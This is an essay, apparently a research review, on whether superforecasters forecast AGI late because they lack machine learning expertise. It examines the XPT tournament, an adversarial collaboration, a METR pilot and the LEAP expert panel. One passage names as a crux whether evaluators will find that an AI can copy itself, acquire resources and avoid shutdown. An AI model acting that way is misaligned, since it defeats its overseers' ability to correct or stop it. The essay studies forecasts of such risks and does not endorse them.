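The specialists gave higher probabilities than the non-specialists to all three countries that went nuclear and lower ones to most of those that didn't. They overestimated the risk less, even though people who study proliferation have a professional interest in making it sound likely and Tetlock and colleagues had predicted that they would raise more false alarms. So working on something alarming or exciting does not always lead people to expect too much of it.

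The specialists' advantage was also larger for longer-range forecasts. One measure of discrimination is how often a randomly chosen country that went nuclear received a higher probability than a randomly chosen country that didn't. For the specialists this was 98% at five years and 97% at 25, while for the others it fell from 93% to 89%. This is the best evidence from any field that specialist knowledge can improve forecasts over periods as long as those in the AGI debate.

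The nuclear result is also weak evidence, because there were at most 15 nuclear specialists and only three countries went nuclear. The specialists' advantage would have survived if Iran alone had acquired nuclear weapons, but it would have disappeared quickly if Iran's neighbours had then done the same. Tetlock and colleagues accept that the result may be a fluke, since researchers who compare enough groups on enough topics will find some wins for specialists by chance.

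The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested why knowledge helped in predicting which countries would build a bomb but not which borders would change. He argued that specialists should have an advantage when the causes of an event are fairly regular, but not so regular that everyone can see what will happen. If the causes are too irregular, nobody can predict the event. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for each. Borders change for too many different reasons, and someone who understands separatism in Sri Lanka may know little about Canada.

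Etel Solingen, another commentator, thought the non-specialist forecasters had relied on a popular theory that states with dangerous neighbours want their own bomb, and had given too little weight to domestic politics and sanctions. The forecasts mostly fit her account. The non-specialists gave South Korea and Japan a 10% chance each, while the specialists gave them 5%. Both countries could have built a bomb, and the specialists seem to have understood better why they probably wouldn't.

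### Base rates, crowds and effort

Specialist knowledge matters less when forecasters can look up how often something happens. The US Supreme Court reverses about 70% of the decisions it reviews, so a person who always predicts a reversal will seem to know the law fairly well. Leech and Yagudin could not tell whether the forecasters in one study of the court had done much better than someone using that strategy, because about 80% of the decisions that term were reversals. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, mention graduate admissions and parole violations as other subjects on which simple statistical models often beat intuition.

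Specialists can also fail to use information that everyone has. In *Predicting elections*, Graefe (2018) examined 452 expert forecasts of the popular vote in four US presidential elections. The experts correctly judged whether the polls were too high or too low for a candidate in 62% of the forecasts, but the typical forecast was 7% less accurate than a simple average of that day's polls. The experts had information that the polls lacked, but they misjudged how much to adjust for it. They also made too little use of fundamentals, such as the state of the economy. Combining their forecasts with the polls and a forecast from the fundamentals reduced the error.

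AGI has no agreed base rate, so forecasters have to choose a comparison class. Some critics of superforecasters think the whole dispute is about this choice, and they regard advanced AI as more like a new species than an ordinary technology. Knowledge of AI should help forecasters choose, but it does not determine which class they should choose.

How researchers combine forecasts can matter more than whose forecasts they are. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the Good Judgment Project's best algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. A newspaper that compares such an aggregate with one professor is mostly comparing a crowd with an individual. The same problem arises in the AI debate whenever someone compares the median of 80 superforecasters with the opinion of one laboratory's chief executive or the median of five AI experts.

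Effort and incentives are hard to separate from skill. Good Judgment's volunteers received points, rankings and a gift card worth about $150 a year, and the best of them spent a lot of time on their forecasts. Experts usually have other jobs and little reason to work hard on a short survey. David Manheim, a forecaster, has argued that superforecasting amounts to intelligence, open-mindedness and caring about the answer. If so, any specialist with those traits should be able to learn it. Leech and Yagudin gave a 33% chance that expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly are enough to match the best forecasters.

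They also found that top forecasters vary widely. In Foretell, a forecasting tournament on technology and security, a team that included Yagudin had a relative Brier score four times better than the team officially made up of top forecasters. One tournament can't show how much the groups differ in general, but it suggests that the title "top forecaster" is only a rough guide to who will do best on a new subject.

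### Between geopolitics and chess

Some forecasters who work on AI place forecasting questions on a spectrum from geopolitics to chess. Which move will win a chess game is a kind of forecasting question, and nobody would consult a superforecaster instead of a grandmaster. A grantmaker deciding whether to fund an organization is also making a forecast, probably a better one than a superforecaster would make. On this view, specialists gain the advantage as a subject becomes more specialized and complex. How soon the answer comes matters less, although questions about the distant future are often complex too.

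Critics of superforecasters would put AI towards the chess end. Leech and Yagudin argue that predicting scaling laws or new capabilities requires understanding them, which takes some knowledge of machine learning. They suggest looking beyond generalists to machine learning professionals who enjoy forecasting. Critics could therefore cite their review, but Leech and Yagudin give this suggestion only 40% confidence and say that a lack of data limited all their findings.

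Defenders would put AI closer to geopolitics, because when AGI arrives depends on regulation, investment and public acceptance as well as technical progress. Nobody has a good forecasting record in all of these, and an expert in one may overrate its importance. A generalist at least has practice combining evidence from different fields.

The spectrum also does not account for feedback, which chess grandmasters get from every game. Stockbrokers work on a highly specialized subject too, yet Shanteau lists them among the experts who perform poorly. A subject can be as technical as chess and still give its specialists no advantage in forecasting.

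An AGI forecast is easier to compare with forecasts in other fields if it is split into parts. Forecasting how much compute will be available in three years is like forecasting nuclear proliferation. Companies need chips, electricity and money, and they start building data centres years before they use them, much as a weapons programme leaves signs long before a test. A specialist who knows what to look for should do well here. Whether governments will restrict AI is an ordinary political question, the kind on which superforecasters have earned their reputation. How much compute or skill would be enough for AGI is unlike either question, because no one has ever observed how much is enough.

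Where specialists did well over 25 years, they expected more change in Pakistan and less in Taiwan, rather than more change everywhere. The XPT's AI experts have not yet shown this kind of skill, because progress was fast on all four AI benchmarks that have resolved. Distinguishing real understanding from a general expectation of fast progress would require a set of AI questions on which some advances arrived and others didn't.

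## What forecasters wrote, and what happened when the groups debated

If superforecasters predict late dates for AGI because they know too little about machine learning, their written reasons should contain mistakes that a specialist would catch. Their forecasts should also move towards the specialists' when the two groups exchange information. The XPT's team rationales and months of debate allow a rough test of both predictions.

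The rationales attribute arguments to teams, so a reader usually can't tell whether a superforecaster or an expert made a particular point. People also sometimes settle on a number first and look for reasons afterwards. Both limits apply to the table, which sorts some of the main arguments.

| Argument | Kind | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Chips cost what an old article says | Factual error | Better prices were already available |
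| The most expensive experiments may be secret, so forecast lower | Misread question | Secret experiments counted too |
| Quantum computers may speed up training | Weak technical claim | It made forecasts earlier, not later |
| Training costs have stayed near $10 million | Incomplete fact | True only of published models |
| AI keeps reaching milestones ahead of schedule | Known but discounted | The superforecasters' median date was still 2060 |
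| Scaling laws may not hold | Judgement | Specialists disagreed about this too |
| Recent progress may be hype, like earlier progress | Judgement | The history is real but may be a poor guide |

### Why the teams expected cheap training runs

Published training runs really had cost around $10 million for several years. One team noted that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program of 2017, and PaLM, a Google language model of 2022, were both in that range. But over the past decade, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, spending on compute had grown much faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. OpenAI had probably just spent far more than $10 million on GPT-4, but that model was still secret.

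The XPT question covered unreleased models as well as published ones. Hadshar could not tell whether forecasters had overlooked this, disagreed that secret models would cost more, or misunderstood the question. Some gave secrecy as a reason to forecast lower, which suggests that at least a few had misunderstood the question.

The error about chip prices shows that people can find a mistake without correcting it. The team that made it noted that its members had mostly used outdated data and concluded that its forecast was faulty for every date. It warned readers about the number but apparently didn't change it.

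Another team rejected a fast trend and then expected almost no growth. It calculated that on the trend OpenAI had reported in 2018, the largest training run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the entire budgets of the biggest companies. The team was right that this couldn't happen, but it could have used a slower trend. Hadshar notes that later analysis, based on more data, put the doubling time at about six months instead of 3.6. Even if costs had doubled only once a year from GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020, they would have reached about $74 million in 2024 and $4.7 billion in 2030, which is 47 times the superforecasters' median. On current estimates, costs doubled about every nine months between GPT-3 and GPT-4.5.

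Many of the other arguments were about business. Teams mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google, and one suggested that companies had been spending on AI for status and would soon stop. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth of models, so that costs would level off after 2030 or even fall. Yet chips had become steadily cheaper over the previous decade, and companies had responded by spending more. A forecaster could have learned this from past spending without knowing how to train a model.

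One team expected total spending to rise while single experiments stayed small, because developers would build systems from separately trained parts. Something somewhat similar happened, but for a different reason. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to things such as smaller experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. But that tenth was still about $500 million, which, even spread over several models, makes a median forecast of $35 million for the largest single run look far too low.

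The teams also recorded good reasons to expect higher spending, including fierce competition between wealthy companies. According to one rationale, low and high forecasts differed mainly in their starting points. Those who forecast low took the current cost and multiplied it by a modest amount, while those who forecast high asked what a company or government could afford if AI proved valuable. Both groups could have known the same facts about machine learning.

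The second step of the charge may also have cause and effect partly backwards, since doubts about AGI may have led superforecasters to forecast low spending. In the discussion of Hadshar's personal assessment, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, one reader suggests that superforecasters who thought AGI needed less compute would probably have forecast more spending too. Companies pay for a training run when they expect it to be worth the money, so someone who doubts that larger models will be much more useful has a reason to expect cheap runs. Correcting that person's figures for past spending would not remove the doubt.

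### Why they expected AGI late

The rationales on AGI dates contain fewer obvious mistakes. Teams cited GPT-3, image generators such as DALL-E 2, and Gato, a DeepMind program that could do many different tasks. They knew that Cotra had moved her date earlier and that Metaculus forecasts had also become much earlier that year. One team listed the forecasts of Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, who gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060. Another noted that researchers had been reaching milestones faster than expected.

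Teams disagreed about how much weight to give this evidence. In one team, a few members expected advanced AI within a decade because of the latest models, while others pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions. The team saw the main difference as "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Its members had evidently discussed the same models and drawn different conclusions from them.

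The doubts about scaling came partly from specialists. Teams wrote that many experts thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, not just more compute and data, which was a fair description of expert opinion in 2022. One team cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who had criticized overconfidence among deep learning researchers. Another noted that earlier methods had also advanced rapidly before reaching their limits. A superforecaster who knew nothing about AI could have believed the wrong specialists, but the specialists would have disagreed however much the superforecaster knew.

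Hadshar also quotes arguments that have little to do with AI's capabilities. One team doubted that developers would bother to prove that a powerful system could win at *Montezuma's Revenge*, as the question about advanced AI required. Others mentioned war, regulation or a catastrophe that stopped research, and one mentioned the possibility that we live in a simulation whose creators won't let us build AGI. A forecaster could accept every technical argument for rapid progress and still give a later date for reasons like these.

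Some of the weakest technical reasoning supported earlier dates. Several teams thought quantum computers might greatly increase the compute available for training, and one cited a Chinese quantum computer's success in 2020. That machine performed a specialized calculation and could not have trained a language model. If a machine learning researcher had corrected this mistake, the forecasters who relied on it should have moved their dates later, whereas the charge implies that they would have moved them earlier.

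Critics could reply that what the teams left out is clearer evidence of ignorance. In the rationales Hadshar quotes, nobody uses a scaling law to estimate how much a given increase in compute would improve a model. Teams usually treated whether scaling would "hold" as a yes-or-no question. One team admitted, "The majority of our team might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI." This criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to the experts on those teams.

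The forecasts also varied widely. On the question about Bostrom, the forecast in one rationale was a 55% chance by 2030 and certainty by 2050, while in another it was almost no chance by 2030 and 15% to 40% by 2050. Participants had four months and could read the other teams' arguments, so a lack of access to information doesn't convincingly explain the whole spread.

### What McCluskey saw

McCluskey said he noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise, but he saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so there may have been such people on other teams. He thought the organisers could not offer enough money or prestige to attract the very best experts. If his impression was typical, the XPT had too few specialists to show whether their knowledge would change superforecasters' minds.

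McCluskey describes one case in which information did help. A participant found it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed the person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the same participant had other similar doubts that never came up. This fits the charge of ignorance, though it is a single example told by the person who did the persuading. Another participant, an expert, also remembered convincing quite a few people to take AI risk more seriously by raising points they hadn't considered and clearing up misread questions, but thought this made little difference overall.

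McCluskey had less success countering the belief that recent progress was hype. He could not get the sceptics to look closely enough at the technology to see why he disagreed. He admits that he was also badly prepared, because he had spent so much time among people who took rapid AI progress for granted that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought otherwise. His impression was that the most general AI systems had gone from matching under 1% of human cognition a decade earlier to about 10% in 2022, but he could not support this with solid evidence.

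This makes it harder to tell why the groups failed to agree. The superforecasters may have ignored good evidence, or they may have ignored a confident claim from someone who couldn't support it, which is usually sensible. Knowledge that people can't put into words may improve their own forecasts, but it can't do much to improve other people's.

The format did not help either. Participants had 59 questions to discuss, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. The debate lasted nearly three months, but McCluskey thought it became much less productive after a couple of weeks. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how quickly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

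### How the experts' spending forecast fell

On most AI questions the two groups stayed well apart, but they came close to agreement on the cost of the largest training run. By McCluskey's reading of the tournament's report, the AI experts cut their forecast for 2030 from $10 billion to $180 million. Other readers of the report also say that the experts started far above the superforecasters and came down, while the superforecasters rose slightly. The experts' figure began at least a hundred times as high as the superforecasters' and ended less than twice as high.

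The experts revised their forecast in the wrong direction. GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million, more than twice their revised forecast for 2030, almost six years early. Nobody knows yet whether their original forecast of $10 billion was right, but it now looks much more plausible than the revised one. Costs would reach $10 billion by 2030 if they doubled about every 15 months, which is slower than they have risen since GPT-3.

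So few AI experts answered that the size of the change may be misleading. Suppose five experts had forecast $150 million, $180 million, $10 billion, $12 billion and $20 billion. The median is $10 billion. If only the middle expert changed their forecast, to $170 million, the median would fall to $180 million. Experts dropping out between rounds could have had a similar effect.

If the experts did change their minds, the scoring rules may have encouraged some of them to do so. McCluskey explains that on questions about dates after 2030, reciprocal scoring rewarded forecasts close to the median of the participants a person had not interacted with. Superforecasters were the majority on almost every question. For example, 33 superforecasters, two AI experts and five other experts answered the question about the most compute used in an AI experiment. Even if all seven experts had given higher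 answers than every superforecaster, the median of the 40 answers would still have been halfway between two superforecasters' answers. An expert who wanted a good score on such a question would therefore do best to answer like a superforecaster, whatever the expert believed.

However, the organisers scored questions about 2030 against what happened, so this incentive does not directly explain the fall from $10 billion. It may have contributed indirectly, since people who lower their 2050 forecast usually want their 2030 forecast to be consistent with it. The number of superforecasters could also have influenced the experts without any scoring rule. An expert who hears the same objection from five people may find it more convincing than it deserves, even if all five took it from the same article.

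Experts also had some reason to defer to people with better forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the questions resolved so far, so deferring would not have helped the experts on average. McCluskey, a superforecaster, did not defer. His median forecasts were $300 million for 2024 and $12 billion for 2030, and the 2024 forecast was close to the estimated cost of GPT-4.5.

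The episode counts against the simplest version of the charge in two ways. First, people who knew more about AI did not raise the superforecasters' forecast much, and the superforecasters may have talked them out of a better one. Second, although the two groups nearly agreed on spending, their median years for advanced AI were still 14 years apart at the end of the tournament. If ignorance of spending were the main cause of that gap, the dates would probably have moved closer together too.

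McCluskey reports that the AI experts and the superforecasters converged somewhat on AI risk even though the superforecasters became more sceptical during the debate, so the experts' estimates must have fallen further. He was unsure how much weight to give the superforecasters' growing scepticism because he had seen little evidence that either group knew much that he didn't. He wondered whether some of the changes were "the blind leading the blind".

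### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a smaller group much more time on a single disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which people who disagree try to find out why. The project recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All 11 concerned participants were domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

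The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to one another online and by video. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

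Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the groups' continued disagreement. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Members of each group could also summarize the other side's arguments well. Karger says in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he has seen no evidence that participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours. But nobody has tried that, and a critic could fairly say that 80 hours spent on arguments about AI risk is no substitute for years of building models.

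The collaboration also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the most informative was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that learning the outcome would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

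The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. For these figures to be consistent, a negative result must lower their estimate to about 0.09%, because 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% is roughly 0.1%. They would therefore change their minds a great deal if the finding occurred, but they were about 99% sure of a result that would barely change their estimate. People can be open to evidence in this sense and still have no reason to expect to end up agreeing.

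Progress in many AI capabilities, though often debated, was a weak crux. The groups differed more over what counts as good evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics distrusted these and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. The sceptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the fate of large mammals after humans arrived on most continents.

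Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics apparently expected a very long delay between capable AI and AI that dominates the world, partly because some thought that physical abilities would matter and that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

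The study is about catastrophe rather than AGI, so it can't directly explain the 14-year gap in the XPT. Forecasters who agree about 2100 could also disagree widely about 2040. But the study suggests one reason why superforecasters' dates depend so much on how AGI is defined. Someone who expects AI to match people at most cognitive work but to change the economy slowly will give a fairly early date if the definition is based on abilities and a much later one if it is based on economic effects. Machine learning expertise would help with the first date, but the second depends just as much on how companies, governments and workers respond.

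### METR's pilot study

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the source of the disagreement by asking people to assume certain facts instead of debating them. They surveyed ten superforecasters and eight experts in forecasting AI. One expert had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a related subject, and three more had done machine learning research. The other three qualified because they had experience forecasting AI progress, so the group was not typical of machine learning researchers.

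The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed, so that the growth in effective compute that took six years from 2018 to 2024 would happen again within some two-year period before 2029. No single benchmark can measure this growth, because newer models can do things that older ones can't, so the question relied on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value.

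The experts gave this acceleration a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. When both groups assumed that AI systems had become better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| AI beats researchers at month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% | 2.5 points |

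About four fifths of the gap disappeared when the superforecasters assumed that AI could do a month of research. This suggests that they had doubted AI would gain that capability in time, but largely agreed with the experts about what would follow if it did. This result supports the charge better than anything in the XPT debate, because knowledge of machine learning should help people predict how soon AI will be able to do that much research.

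Suppose a superforecaster gives acceleration an 18% chance if AI gains the capability and a 3% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is 8% if the capability has a one-in-three chance, since 1/3 × 18% + 2/3 × 3% = 8%. The 3% is invented, and group medians need not fit together like one person's probabilities. But the example shows that a superforecaster could start at 8% without thinking the capability impossible.

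The experts' figures are harder to explain. If AI that can do month-long research makes rapid acceleration more likely, experts who assume such AI exists should raise their estimate, unless they were already almost certain it would. They may have been, or the median may mask changes in both directions. With eight people, one or two answers can determine the result, and METR describes the findings as only suggestive.

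Telling forecasters to assume a capability doesn't teach them anything about machine learning. It also removes every reason to doubt the capability, whether technical ignorance, general caution or an expectation that governments will intervene. The convergence therefore shows what the two groups disagreed about, but not why. A superforecaster who knew the technical literature well and still expected a delay would have changed their forecast the same way.

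Participants agreed less under other assumptions. When they assumed that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the participating experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. They may have doubted the panel's judgement, or thought that replacing researchers would speed up progress by less. Assuming that AI performed above human level on RE-Bench made little difference to either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected it.

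The pilot also asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed that AI progress would accelerate threefold or tenfold, but they remained far apart because their estimates rose by similar proportions from very different starting points.

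The forecasters' written reasons help to explain this. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use on a huge scale. The superforecasters were divided about whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events even if it did. The disagreement about whether AGI had arrived is partly about AI and what the question implied, but the disagreement about its effects depends much more on the rest of the world. Doubling world energy consumption in a year would require adding roughly as much energy supply as the world already has, and knowing how to train a model helps little in judging whether people or machines could do that.

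## Whether technical background predicts forecasts within one panel

The XPT and METR's pilot study each included so few AI specialists that one or two people could change a group's median. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's roughly monthly survey, is much larger, and people from several professions answer the same questions. If technical knowledge makes people expect faster progress, computer scientists and AI company staff should forecast more progress than economists and policy researchers, and superforecasters should forecast less than any technical group.

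### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first three surveys, or waves. The table counts everyone who completed at least one wave.

| Group | Members | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors |
| AI company staff | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
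| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Most work at institutes such as RAND, Brookings and Epoch AI |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Good Judgment Inc. supplied the names |
| Public | about 1,400 | Mostly keen participants in earlier studies |

The institute wanted experts policymakers would be likely to consult. It invited highly cited AI researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, people who had worked on leading models, and staff of policy institutes. It then sorted them by current employer, so a machine learning researcher who moved from a university to Google counts as company staff.

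Economists and policy researchers make up 55% of the experts. The institute weights the four professions equally when it reports medians, so those two groups still have half the weight.

Experts receive about $167 for each survey and superforecasters about $83, and both can win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued rationales. The institute measures accuracy with proper scoring rules, which give people their best expected score when they state what they really believe. For most quantities, participants give a central forecast and a range they think has a 50% chance of containing the answer. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as the median expert.

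Every LEAP question comes with background information and, where possible, historical data. That makes mistakes like the outdated chip prices in the XPT less likely, so LEAP mostly tests whether technical people draw different conclusions from the same facts. It could easily miss differences in what people knew beforehand.

### Comparing the professions

Murphy and colleagues took 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly means more AI progress, and compared all six pairs of professions on each. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Murphy and colleagues consider this close to what chance would produce and conclude that the professions expect similar futures. They think the result casts doubt on two popular beliefs, that economists are sceptical about AI and that company staff are unusually optimistic.

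Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results, fewer than the 32 found. An excess that large would be unlikely if the comparisons were independent, but they overlap heavily, because someone who expects fast progress by 2027 usually expects it by 2030 too. The total could still include a few real differences.

The groups are also small. Murphy and colleagues measure how far apart two groups are by comparing every member of one with every member of the other. They take the share of pairs in which the first group's member expects more progress and subtract the share in which the second group's member does. The result is zero for groups that are alike and 100% for groups that don't overlap. Experts and the public differ by 16% on average, and experts and superforecasters by 9.8%.

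With 76 computer scientists and 68 economists, a real difference of 9.8% would be statistically significant only about one time in six, and a difference of 16% about two times in five. The comparison is therefore good evidence against a very large difference between the professions, but much weaker evidence against a difference the size of the gap between experts and superforecasters, which is the relevant size here.

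Experts disagree a great deal, and profession seems to explain little of their disagreement. When the institute asked what share of US working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more. The typical expert's own uncertainty range was about as wide, from 9% to 28%. Across all questions of this kind, differences between experts account for 51% of the total variance and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. Most of that 51% must come from disagreement within professions.

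However, a job title is a crude measure of technical knowledge. A policy researcher at Epoch AI may know the literature on scaling laws better than a professor who works on another part of AI. Comparing people by their knowledge of machine learning, even if self-rated, would test the charge more directly. Murphy and colleagues plan to study what drives the experts' disagreement.

They have already made a similar comparison for forecasting skill, using 832 members of the public who had been scored on 24 earlier questions about events less than six months away, such as the closing price of a share. The more accurate half expected less AI progress than the other half in 28% of forecasts and more in 22%, with no clear difference in the rest. The people who were better at short-range forecasting were not much more sceptical about AI, so skill alone probably doesn't explain why superforecasters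 have tended to expect less progress.

### Where superforecasters and experts differ

In the first three waves, superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable answers in 69% of the 68 forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same tendency in the fourth wave, at the end of 2025. If superforecasters lacked technical familiarity, we would expect them to forecast less progress, but the questions with the largest gaps are not especially technical.

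One of the widest gaps concerned self-driving cars, which provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expected 20% by the end of 2030 and the median superforecaster 8%. The experts' figure requires the share to double about every 12 months, and the superforecasters' about every 15. The experts' arguments for high and low forecasts took little knowledge of how to train a neural network. Those who gave high forecasts pointed out that Waymo was more than doubling each year, while those who gave low ones said that each city needs its own adjustments.

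On drug discovery, however, superforecasters gave the higher forecast. They expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 45% of sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

Experts, superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers to a question about pure capability. The institute asked in 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If technical ignorance were lowering the superforecasters' forecasts, their answers to this question should have been noticeably lower than the experts'.

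The groups also gave similar forecasts for data-centre capacity, an input to AI progress. In the fourth wave, experts expected the world's largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86, and the difference was not significant. In the XPT, the superforecasters' worst error on an input had been their forecast of spending. By late 2025, though, the building boom was so widely reported that forecasters didn't need specialist knowledge to be aware of it.

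### AGI dates in spring 2026

In LEAP's eighth wave, the institute asked about AGI directly. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 human performance in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it can't cost more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Participants gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then estimated when this would happen if it did.

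The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The exact years call for some caution, because a footnote in the same article describes the target differently, as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

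These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than ordinary medians would be. If the experts' medians are treated as one person's beliefs, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), which is about halfway between 2050 and 2065, in the late 2050s.

In the XPT, superforecasters dated advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. In LEAP, they dated AGI three years earlier than experts did, and they also gave the earlier date for AI that can do eight-hour software tasks. The old gap has disappeared, at least on the AGI question. The three-year difference is too small to call superforecasters the more optimistic group, since the experts' own quartiles are 26 years apart.

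The change is probably due in part to LEAP having a smaller share of effective altruists among its experts. Under a deliberately broad definition, 28% of them have ties to the movement, or 12% after weighting, whereas 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. A panel with fewer effective altruists would probably give later dates, which could account for much of the change even if nobody had learned anything.

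### Superforecasters changed their minds more

A question about AI's impact allows a cleaner comparison because the same people answered it twice. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10. Participants assigned probabilities to the levels AI might reach by 2040, and the table shows the average level they expected.

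| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which cut the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17. In 2025, superforecasters most often rated "technology of the decade" as the most likely level. Nine months later, they most often chose "technology of the century", which had been the experts' most common choice throughout.

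The superforecasters received no course in machine learning during those nine months. They may have responded to new AI capabilities, in which case public information was enough for them to update. But LEAP's participants can also see the panel's earlier results, so some superforecasters may simply have moved towards the experts' forecasts. The overall shift was modest. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level.

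Experts and superforecasters also gave similar forecasts about AI's dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The superforecasters in the XPT and the later adversarial collaboration were much less worried than the specialists, but those projects asked about far larger catastrophes.

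### How fast and slow forecasters explain themselves

Participants wrote 1.7 million words of rationales in the first three waves. Those who expect fast progress mostly extend recent trends. They cite METR's time horizons, heavy investment and the chance that AI will speed up its own development. One expert wrote that people "fundamentally don't think in exponentials". Those who expect slow progress reply that growth in nature usually levels off, and they cite shortages of energy and good training data. Many also think that current language models will need a new design to go much further.

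Experts drew opposite conclusions from the same few years. One thought that nothing since the release of ChatGPT justified expecting rapid progress in the next five years. Another thought progress over the last three years had been immense and expected highly autonomous systems. A third called the institute's scenario of rapid progress "unhinged". The XPT's teams had split in much the same way.

Some of the most technical arguments supported low forecasts. On the Millennium problems, one participant argued that training a model to surpass the best mathematicians might differ in kind from training it to match them, because reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers can be checked. A mathematician on the panel thought that current models could apply known techniques but not produce deep new ideas. The most common reason for a high forecast was trust in a well-placed source, which may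 be sensible but isn't technical understanding. Participants cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

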